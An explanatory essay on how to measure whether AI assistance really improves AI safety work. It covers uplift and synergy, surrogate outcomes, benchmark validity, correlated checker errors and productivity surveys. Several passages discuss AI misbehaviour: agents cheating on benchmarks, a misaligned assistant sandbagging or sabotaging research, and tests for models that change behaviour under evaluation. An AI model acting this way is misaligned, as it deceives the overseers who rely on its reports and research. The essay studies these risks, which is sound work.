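# Measuring whether AI assistance improves AI safety work

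## What counts as a real improvement in safety work

AI safety work means finding and reducing the ways AI systems can cause harm, including by pursuing aims their developers never intended. AI systems now help with much of this work, and the companies that build them report large gains from the help. A gain may mean that the work goes faster, that more of it gets done, or that a model scores better on a safety test, but none of these guarantees that anyone is safer.

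AI mainly assists with three kinds of safety work. Alignment research develops methods for getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. An alignment audit investigates whether a particular model has harmful aims or behaviours its developer did not intend. In output checking, which is more routine, a person or another AI system reads the code, answers or actions an AI has produced and decides whether to accept them.

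All three appear in one project from August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction. Five agents at a time worked on one fault, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence), by devising training methods and trying them on a small model. Before training, a separate AI monitor read each agent's code and rejected it if it broke the rules, for instance by using test data. Afterwards the team audited the retrained models with Petri, a tool that stages conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. In April Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had described an earlier group of such agents, which chose what to try, shared their findings on a forum and used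 a server that scored each idea. Chen and colleagues caution at the start of their paper that automating alignment research may speed up progress, "but whether it does is hard to measure."

That difficulty matters more now than it did a year ago, because AI is also speeding up the development of more capable AI. METR, an independent evaluation group with access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Safety work can keep up only if it really speeds up too, and some policy proposals already assume that it will. *Safety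 Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models plans to shift computing power into safety research, and in one baseline scenario the shift cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan assumes that safety research builds knowledge that lowers later risk. Developers' evidence on such points has been thin so far. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's staff survey on model use offered little evidence about the overall level of risk.

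### The outcome nobody observes

Uplift is the change in an outcome caused by AI assistance. For any piece of work there are two potential outcomes, one with the assistance and one without it, and uplift is the difference between them:

uplift = Y(with AI) − Y(without AI)

Suppose an auditor spends a week on a model with an AI assistant and finds three faults. Y(with AI) is 3. Y(without AI) is the counterfactual, the number of faults the same auditor would have found in the same week, on the same model, without the assistant. Nobody can observe this number, because the auditor did use the assistant that week. Repeating the audit unaided would not recover it, since the auditor now knows where the faults are. A colleague could audit the same model unaided but has different skills, and last month's unaided audit was of a different model.

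Researchers therefore estimate an average effect instead of the effect in a single case. If a coin toss decides which auditors get the assistant, the two groups differ only by chance at first, and the difference between their mean results estimates the mean uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts trial standards from medicine and the social sciences, offers a useful test for claims about uplift. A claim should specify the people and the task, the AI access they had, the size of the change and its uncertainty, the human outcome, the counterfactual and the period of study. If researchers can't restate a claim with these details, it usually goes beyond its evidence.

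The counterfactual is the item people most often leave vague. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so any measured effect is relative to some earlier tool. For a safety team that already uses AI every day, the realistic alternative to a new assistant may be last year's assistant, in which case Y(without AI) becomes Y(with the earlier AI).

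Safety researchers have mostly used "uplift" for the help that AI might give to someone building a weapon. *Principles and Guidelines* avoids the word as a main label because it presumes improvement, whereas the result of the subtraction above can be zero or negative. Applied to a person's working day, the same idea gives speed uplift (how much longer the tasks done with AI would have taken without it) and value uplift (how much more worthwhile work the person delivers with AI than without it).

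### Better than whom?

Comparing assisted people with unassisted people doesn't show whether the person adds anything to the AI, which a safety team may also want to know. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend running every such study with the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together. They propose two ratios. Uplift is the joint score divided by the human's score. Synergy is the joint score divided by the better of the two solo scores, so a value above 1 means that the pair did better than either did alone.

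The two ratios can point in opposite directions. An earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), describes a set of experiments that changed the task but kept the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and people with the AI's advice scored 69%. The uplift was 14 percentage points, but the AI did better alone. At classifying images of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and people with the AI's advice scored 90%. The uplift was only nine points, but there was synergy, because the combination did better than either people or the AI alone. The reviewers guess that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

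This pattern has held up across many studies. The 2024 review pooled 370 results from 106 experiments using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Assisted people scored 0.64 higher than unassisted people, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. An update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers far more work with generative AI and finds 0.53 for the first comparison, over 1,955 results, and −0.35 for the second, over 171. Results vary widely around both averages. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, outscored both people alone and the model alone, and they improved even on questions the model could not solve alone.

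Even when synergy falls short, a developer may keep a person in a safety audit because it does not yet trust the AI to work alone. Uplift is then the relevant measure. But the shortfall does mean that adding a human reviewer to a strong AI checker does not guarantee better checking.

Comparing a new model with an old one is a different kind of measurement. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, OpenAI has used "uplift" to mean changes in performance between model versions. METR's finding about Anthropic's pace also concerns models measured against earlier ones. These comparisons are cheaper to repeat than trials with people, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its test scores, with new trials as spot checks. Without some such link between test scores and uplift, a model's better score is weak evidence of what an auditor will achieve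 with it.

All of these comparisons need a ground truth to score against, meaning a correct answer known independently of the person or AI under test. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) defines synergy by two conditions, Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X), where F is the pair's final answer, H the human's, A the AI's, and X the ground truth. The ground truth is easy to get for bird photographs, but there may be nobody who knows whether a new model has hidden aims.

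### From activity to reduced risk

Safety work reduces risk in steps. It starts with activity, such as running experiments or completing audits. That activity may produce an output, such as developing a training method that works or finding a real fault. Someone then has to use the output, by training a released model with the method or by holding back the faulty system. Risk can fall only after that, meaning that fewer harmful things happen than would have otherwise.

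A gain can disappear at any step. Commenting on Thomas Kwa's forum post about Anthropic's reported gains, one participant said AI coding let them test many more product ideas than before, but they found good ones about as often as ever. Their activity rose greatly, but their output perhaps didn't rise at all. Similarly, an excellent audit finding changes nothing if the developer releases the model anyway.

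Most measurements cover only activity or output. Usage logs and counts of code measure activity. Experiments usually measure output, using a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the outcome that matters. Chen and colleagues did more than most. They kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, also ran the Petri audits, and tried the methods on larger models. Their main score is the share of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score that a method closes, so a 1 means a perfect result on the benchmarks. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and adds that the team did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The study therefore gives good evidence about output but leaves the last two steps open.

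Teams have ordinary reasons to stop at measures like the number of audits completed in a month, instead of going on to measure how much harm the work prevented. They cannot count accidents that did not happen. The harms that matter most are also rare, may come years after the work, and depend on many other things.

### Four ways for a finding to be wrong

Methodologists have a standard vocabulary for judging how much a study can show. *Principles and Guidelines* takes this vocabulary from the work of William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell.

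Internal validity is the degree to which the AI, and nothing else, caused the measured difference. If the most motivated auditors adopt the assistant first, their better results may come from their motivation rather than from the assistant.

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is supposed to capture. A study that counts finished audits but reports on "audit quality" lacks construct validity, even if its randomisation is careful.

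A study has statistical conclusion validity when it has enough data, and a sound enough analysis, to tell an effect from noise. Researchers weaken it when they try twelve outcomes and report only the best one.

External validity is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, models and settings. A finding about students using one model on a two-hour exercise may not hold for professional auditors using its successor.

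Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. A flawless trial with a badly chosen outcome gives what *Principles and Guidelines* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question."

### An audit team with and without AI

A made-up example shows how much the later steps of the chain matter. Suppose one AI system in ten is unsafe. Without AI help, a team of auditors checks 20 systems a month, catches 60% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. With an AI assistant, the team checks 60 systems a month but catches only 45% of the unsafe ones, perhaps because each system gets less attention. It still wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

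| Monthly average | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems audited | 20 | 60 |
| Unsafe systems among them | 2 | 6 |
| Unsafe systems caught | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Unsafe systems cleared by mistake | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Safe systems flagged by mistake | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| All systems cleared | 17.9 | 54.6 |
| Chance that a cleared system is unsafe | 4.5% | 6.0% |

The team's manager would see the number of audits triple and the number of unsafe systems caught more than double, from 1.2 to 2.7 a month. The missed systems would not show up in any monthly count, because nobody knows that they are unsafe. Detecting the drop in the catch rate from 60% to 45% would require knowing which systems were actually unsafe. It would also require about 170 unsafe systems in each group, by the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). The unaided group would take about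 seven years to reach that number at two unsafe systems a month.

Has the AI made things safer? It depends on what happens to the systems that the auditors do not reach.

Suppose developers release systems even when the team hasn't audited them, and six of 60 systems are unsafe. Without AI, the team audits 20 systems and misses an average of 0.8 unsafe ones. The 40 unaudited systems include four more, so 4.8 unsafe systems are released. With AI, the team audits all 60 more hurriedly and misses 3.3. The AI reduces unsafe releases here, and would do so at any catch rate above 20%, because the unaided team catches only 1.2 of the six unsafe systems.

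Suppose no system is released until it passes an audit. The unaided team clears 0.8 unsafe systems a month and the assisted team clears 3.3, so the AI does harm. Part of that increase comes from auditing three times as many systems, and a developer could fairly object that the unaided team would eventually get through the same queue. But even over the same 60 systems, which would take the unaided team three months, the assisted team clears more unsafe ones (3.3 versus 2.4). To match the unaided team per system, it would have to raise its catch rate back to 60%.

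Real release policies fall somewhere between the two. With these figures, the AI lowers the monthly number of unsafe releases only if more than about 62% of the systems the team could not audit without it would otherwise have been released unaudited. The auditors cannot learn that percentage from measuring their own work, however accurately, because it depends on what developers do.

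## Why a measured gain can fail to be a real one

Nearly every measurement of AI's help with safety work relies on a proxy, because nobody can observe the harm that the work prevents. Medicine has the same problem when measuring a treatment's effect on deaths would take years. Trials often track something they can measure sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which statisticians call a surrogate outcome. This can save years, but a harmful treatment can look successful if the surrogate is a bad one.

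### The heart drugs that did their job

Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely than others to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives, and its design favoured the drugs. According to *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), the researchers randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress.

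NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The researchers could not explain the extra deaths. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) records that fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were no more common on the drugs, so a trial that counted those instead of deaths would have missed the harm.

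In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for judging surrogates, gives the formal conditions. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, the main one is, in simplified form:

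risk of T, given S and Z = risk of T, given S

Once you know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment they had should not help you predict their risk any better. This is the main condition, but the surrogate must also predict the outcome. Irregular heartbeats predicted death but failed the main condition, because the drugs evidently changed the risk of death in some other way.

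The condition also applies to safety work. Suppose two models get the same score on a deception benchmark, one trained with a method people devised and the other with a method AI agents found. The score is a valid surrogate only if the two models are equally likely to deceive people in real use. The condition fails if the agents' method raised the score without reducing real deception.

This standard is "very high, and probably unrealistic" even in medicine, according to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*. But medical researchers can at least collect trials that measured both the surrogate and deaths. Safety researchers have hardly any data on the true outcome, so they mostly have to argue for their surrogates instead of testing them.

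### When the measure becomes a target

The surrogate in CAST was misleading even though nobody gamed it. Proxies also become less reliable when people or machines work to improve their scores on them, which is known as Goodhart's law.

AI assistance makes this problem worse because it makes searching cheap. Suppose that one training method in 200 raises a benchmark score by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark, and that any such method outscores the honest ones. A human team that tries ten methods and keeps the best has a 5% chance of ending up with a flawed one. A group of AI agents that tries 1,000 methods has a 99% chance. The benchmark is equally good in both cases, and the agents need no intention to cheat. (Researchers have also caught agents cheating outright.)

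Luck has a similar but milder effect. If scores vary as much through random error as through real quality, only about half of the winning method's lead over the average method is real. Retesting the winner on new questions removes the effect of luck, but not of flaws the new questions share with the old ones, so a held-out test should be a different kind of test from the one the agents could see. Chen and colleagues used a hidden benchmark and Petri audits for this purpose.

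### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing from the start. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general ability. The researchers combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, using the direction along which the models differed most. They then correlated this capability score with the models' results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

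| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts (used in research on supervising strong AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Fairness in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
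| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, which gives a baseline for judging how closely a safety benchmark tracks capability. A developer could raise its ETHICS score just by training a bigger model, then present the rise as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Sycophancy scores correlated negatively with capability, meaning that more capable models did worse, so capability gains alone would not have produced progress on sycophancy.

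These models are now old, and the correlations may have changed. The criticism also applies mainly to comparisons between different models. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated confidence departs from the truth. Across language models it almost duplicates accuracy (a 95.5% correlation), but it may isolate calibration well when researchers compare techniques on one model. A study of AI-assisted safety work can therefore apply every method, human or AI, to the same starting model.

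A newer study looked at how safety benchmarks relate to each other. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates a test-taker's ability θ together with each question's difficulty b and its discrimination a, meaning how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers:

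P(safe answer) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of giving the safe answer.

Safety appears to involve several abilities. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. The researchers labelled the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and the first two were almost unrelated. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, largely duplicated each other (a correlation of 0.89). Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, on which models score higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful.

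A model can raise its average safety score by refusing more requests of every kind. This matters for automated research because Anthropic lists HarmBench among the public benchmarks that make alignment failures measurable. An agent told to improve only that score could succeed by making the model refuse indiscriminately, and only a second test, such as OR-Bench-Hard, would reveal that the model was refusing harmless requests too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut the cost of running several benchmarks by 97–99% by choosing about ten informative questions for each model. They caution that reproducing a benchmark's results with a short test does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

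### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Where no benchmark exists, a person or, increasingly, another AI has to read the work. A second check adds much only if it fails on different things from the first. Suppose two models each misjudge 10% of claims. They will both be wrong on 1% of claims if their errors are independent, but on about 3.3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.25, so the second model will miss more than three times as many of the first model's mistakes.

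That correlation is realistic, since *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found an average of 0.25 across pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models. The paper also tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. With probes, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated (0.28).

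Models seem to make more similar errors as they become more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found this even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend, and even more overlap between models that share a developer or architecture. Using a checker from another developer therefore helps, but perhaps not much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a different kind of AI judge from another vendor erred on many of the same cases as ordinary language models.

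Shared errors inflate measured gains in a way that is hard to notice. If an AI assistant writes safety analyses and a related model grades them, the grades will be too high wherever both have the same blind spot. Measuring how much their blind spots overlap usually requires ground truth, which is missing in the cases where people most need a checker. Adding a human reviewer does not make the check fully independent, because human reviewers also share blind spots and often accept a machine's suggestions too readily.

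### Easy targets and assistants that hold back

A team can measure every task correctly and still overstate its progress if it changes which tasks it does. According to Anthropic's August paper, its agents worked on failures with public benchmarks rather than problems such as supervising AI on work that people struggle to judge. That is a sensible place to start, but a researcher who can finish five benchmark studies in the time one theoretical analysis takes has a good reason to keep choosing benchmark studies. The team's output then grows without any progress on the problems it neglects.

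Even without that drift, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain. If a project needs 50 days of measurable work and 50 days of judgment, and AI makes the measurable work ten times faster, the project still takes 55 days. The overall speed-up is 1.8 times, although a survey covering only the measurable tasks would show a tenfold speed-up.

A misaligned AI assistant could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or sabotage the research it produces. A trial would understate what the assistant can do if it held back during the trial, and would overstate its value if it helped fully then but held back in real work. Randomising the trial would not correct this overestimate.

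Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested ways to detect models that change their behaviour under evaluation. They instructed models to be unusually cautious, either throughout a test or on only part of it, and looked for improbable patterns of answers. This pattern test flagged at least 80% of the runs with partial changes but only 35% of the runs where the model changed its behaviour throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's past results raised detection to 94–97%. However, the models were following simple instructions, and the experiments do not show that these checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

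### The argument from slop

Many researchers who doubt automated safety work worry less about sabotage than about mediocre output that looks plausible, which John Wentworth calls "slop" in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). In the future he considers most likely, a company asks an early, roughly human-level AI how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The AI gives an answer that looks fine at first glance. The company cannot test it safely, believes the problem is solved, and builds the superintelligence. In one variation, a sycophantic AI finds clever arguments for the alignment team's favourite ideas. Confirming that the AI isn't scheming would not help, because an honest AI can also be wrong.

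In the forum debate *Anti-slop interventions* (2025), a critic objected that slop is simply what weak AI produces, so if an AI's safety ideas sound good but don't work, its ideas for building a stronger AI shouldn't work any better. Abram Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change makes a model more capable and discard the failures. They can't do this for effects that take months or years to appear, so ideas that merely convince people survive. He described a programmer who thought an AI coding tool was like magic after a few simple examples, but lost most of that enthusiasm over the next few hours of real use. In safety research, people might not discover that an idea doesn't work until it is too late.

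Demski's answer seems right to me as far as it goes, but it makes the argument depend on feedback. Slop is dangerous mainly where nobody finds out in time that the work is bad.

### Research that nobody can mark

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), also at the UK AI Security Institute, develop this worry into a detailed case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They too set sabotage aside. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI does the research to show that the next is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden objective.

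Some AI safety research tasks are "crisp", meaning experts can agree on the result, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Other tasks are hard to verify because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. The two most important are deciding what a proxy, such as an honesty test, implies about a model's behaviour in the world, and combining many findings into one estimate.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes on such tasks to be harder to spot than human ones. Training an AI on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI errors may also look unfamiliar. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers will have to hurry.

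Even if every paper is sound, combining their findings can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a model initially has a 50% chance of scheming, and each of ten reassuring papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, which still has a 10% chance of being false, and the papers are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, some fifty times higher. Science usually corrects such errors eventually, as physics did when it abandoned the aether, a medium that light waves supposedly needed. But a developer may mistakenly release a dangerous model before the error is corrected.

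One reader of the forum summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* thought it overstated the danger of false confidence. The reader argued that people who know AI work contains slop will trust it less, so millions of AI papers might shift opinion only as much as thousands of human ones, and the main loss would be productivity. This is a fair point about careful readers, but it holds only if they discount AI work by roughly the right amount and a company in a hurry discounts it at all. It is also a separate reason to distrust counts of research output.

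Anthropic's August paper cites Bowkis and colleagues as arguing that flawed human judgment can let an automated researcher's errors go unnoticed. The paper says its own agents are scored on an objective benchmark instead. This addresses the weaknesses of human reviewers, but the result then depends on whether the benchmark is valid, and the approach works only for problems that have a benchmark.

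### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has long defended automating AI safety work. Longterm Wiki reproduces his 2022 reasons for optimism, which include "Evaluation is easier than generation." Checking a completed crossword is easier than solving it, and researchers can often recognise a good experiment that they could not have invented. If this holds for alignment research, people can safely use an AI that has better ideas than they do.

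In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike argues that an AI doing alignment research only has to match human researchers and be trustworthy, and that they can read its work because it is in their own field. He says researchers can already measure progress in many areas, for instance by scoring released models with automated audits. He concedes that his team made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. But he thinks decisions based on research taste take up very little of a researcher's time, and that AI could compensate for poor taste by trying many ideas, filtering the results and replicating the most interesting ones.

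A reader replied that judgment can't be inspected as a separate stage, because an agent writing ordinary code also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and that closely related models may make the same subtle mistakes throughout. The evidence on shared errors supports this reply. Having copies of one model replicate the work would catch random slips, but probably not a misconception they all share.

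In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the research itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it. People rely on process-focused evaluation more than they notice. They usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they have less with an AI, so the same level of scrutiny of the output may not be enough. To judge the process, they need to know whether an AI that behaves well on work they can check will behave well on work they can't.

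How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes some work as "number go up", where a metric settles the question. Much alignment research resembles normal science, which people evaluate fairly well through experiments and predictions. He worries most about conceptual research, such as judging a threat model or an overall safety argument, where people can only think and argue. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve evaluation, by testing methods of supervision, studying how behaviour carries over to new tasks and developing tools that read a model's internal activity. A measured gain on experimental work would then be valuable even if it was not direct evidence about conceptual work.

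### What experiments could settle

Despite their different conclusions, both sides accept that AI can help with safety work that has clear feedback, and both regard the hard-to-verify part as unsolved. They differ on how large that part is and whether progress on the rest will help with it. Experiments could test several of the premises, and Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose versions of most of the tests below.

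| Premise | Who relies on it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss serious errors in AI-written research | Bowkis and colleagues, Wentworth | Hide errors in a set of papers and see which ones reviewers with AI help find |
| People treat related findings as too independent | Bowkis and colleagues | Ask people and AI to forecast linked events whose outcomes are known |
| Checking is easier than producing, even for hard-to-verify work | Leike | Have non-experts judge research with AI help, and score them against experts |
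| Good work on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks | Carlsmith | Train agents on checkable tasks, then test them on finished research projects they have never seen |
| A serious mistake may leave no second chance | Bowkis and colleagues, Wentworth | No safe direct test |

The first test should include human-written papers with similar errors for comparison. Without them, a high miss rate could mean that reviewing is hard in general, whether or not AI had made it harder.

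The third test works because an expert can supply the ground truth that the non-expert lacks. It is only a stand-in for people supervising an AI that knows more than any of them, because in that case no expert could check the answers. The optimists are as cautious about this as their critics. Leike and his Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger both told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that overseeing systems smarter than people remains the crucial untested problem.

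## Surveys, usage logs and company-wide trends

Experiments take months, so most of the figures people quote about AI's help come from quicker methods. Researchers ask workers how much AI helps them, study records of their work with it, or track how fast a whole company is progressing. With all of these methods, how the work would have gone without AI has to be guessed or modelled, and estimates of AI's help range from 1.1x to 13x.

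### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. To measure speed uplift, METR asked them how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was 3x.

Three more questions measured value uplift. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver work as valuable as last month's without AI, how many equally skilled copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI. The medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x, well below the figure for speed.

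The questions about months and fractions should have gotten matching answers, because someone who would have needed two months to do the work would have done half of it in one month. METR found a meaningful gap between the answers, so the wording evidently affects the result. When the same wording was used for different dates, the median respondent put their uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

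Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Other participants came through GitHub, social media and the professional networks of METR's staff, and METR paid about 70% of all participants. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, because half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and people who used AI more reported larger gains. The low response rate alone doesn't show which way the results lean.

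METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They may have lowered their estimates because they know that developers in an earlier METR trial overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. They may also have lowered them too far, or they may do different work from the other groups. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

METR did not report separate results for safety researchers. The closest group is its own staff, who evaluate AI models for dangerous capabilities, so the reason for their low answers matters for safety work. If they gave low answers because they are better calibrated, everyone else's gains are probably smaller than reported. If the reason is the work they do, AI may help less with evaluating models than with other technical jobs.

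METR also examined the seven people who claimed a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more questions. Two had public work to inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two more because their descriptions did not match what it believed agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

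As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median respondent would have given up 29% of that month's salary. This looks roughly consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence because an employee's productivity mostly benefits the employer, and because METR had to rely on an AI model's estimates of people's salaries.

METR still thinks the average answers are plausible. For future surveys, it recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues' gains instead of relying on self-reports.

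### How speed and value come apart

Respondents could answer carefully and still produce the gap between 3x and 2x. For example, a safety researcher with a 40-hour week might use AI to finish 40 hours' worth of core work in 25 hours. They might spend the other 15 hours on extras, such as an interactive dashboard for their data, that would have taken 60 hours by hand but are worth only as much as five hours of core work.

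| | Hours spent with AI | Hours needed by hand | Value, in hours of core work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core work | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Extras | 15 | 60 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 100 | 45 |

The researcher's speed uplift is 100/40, or 2.5x. Without AI, they would have skipped the extras and spent all 40 hours on core work, so their value uplift is 45/40, or about 1.13x.

METR points out that the answer to the speed question also depends on whether people consider the tasks they did with AI or the tasks they would have done anyway. The researcher was 2.5 times as fast on everything they did, but only 1.6 times as fast on the core work (40/25). METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they did with AI, which would inflate their estimates.

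The extras also took 15 hours that could have gone to core work. If there was more core work of equal value to do, those hours would have produced another 24 hours' worth at the same pace, making the value uplift 64/40, or 1.6x. A team can therefore lose most of the benefit of a good tool by using it on tasks that are easy to automate.

A survey question about time saved would not measure all of AI's value, because AI may also let someone do important work that they lack the skills to do without it.

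### Estimating uplift from usage logs

Logs avoid the problem of asking people to remember how they spent their time. A researcher at METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical staff had produced in January 2026, and calculated for each person and day:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

The researcher measured time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was running several agents. To estimate the time without AI, the researcher used one OpenAI model to condense the transcripts and another to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output. The researcher instructed the second model to ignore failed tasks, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

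The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The researcher calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on the productivity gain and expects the real gain to be substantially lower.

One reason is that people use AI for things they would not otherwise do. The researcher examined eight finished pieces of code from one staff member and estimated how long they would have taken without AI. About 47% of that time was for work the person would have skipped without AI. An internal Anthropic survey similarly found that 27% of Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Such work, like the dashboard in the example, adds a lot of "time saved" but perhaps little value.

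The logs also omit the rest of the working day. Someone who codes for four hours with a 4x gain and then spends four hours in meetings gains only 2.5x overall. The judge's estimates were also for a generic engineer, whereas staff mostly do tasks they specialise in and would finish them sooner.

The researcher compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high. Several staff members also estimated their own daily gains, and every answer was below the figure from the logs. Self-reports are often too high, so the even higher log-based figure is hard to accept as a best estimate.

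The true figure could exceed this bound because AI might help even more with work the logs leave out, such as writing or analysis in a chat window, although the researcher thinks this is unlikely for these seven people. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others ran between one and one and a half. Transcripts alone are not enough to tell whether working in parallel is a real advantage that trials miss when participants do one task at a time, or whether it just produces more low-value work.

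### Staff polls at Anthropic

Anthropic has reported larger gains, often based on fewer people. Some appear in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. According to METR, the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 contained surveys of fewer than 20 people, and the card for Claude Mythos contained a Slack poll of 130.

A summary of the Opus 4.5 results shared by forum user wunan gives a median uplift of 2x among heavy users and a mean above 3x. A few large answers can produce this gap in a small group. If 17 people answer 2x and one answers 20x, the mean is 3x.

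Small surveys are also sensitive to mistakes. When METR reviewed the February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's framing and coarse response options.

The claimed productivity gain from Mythos was 4x. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal 4x gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could do everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. The post's author considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

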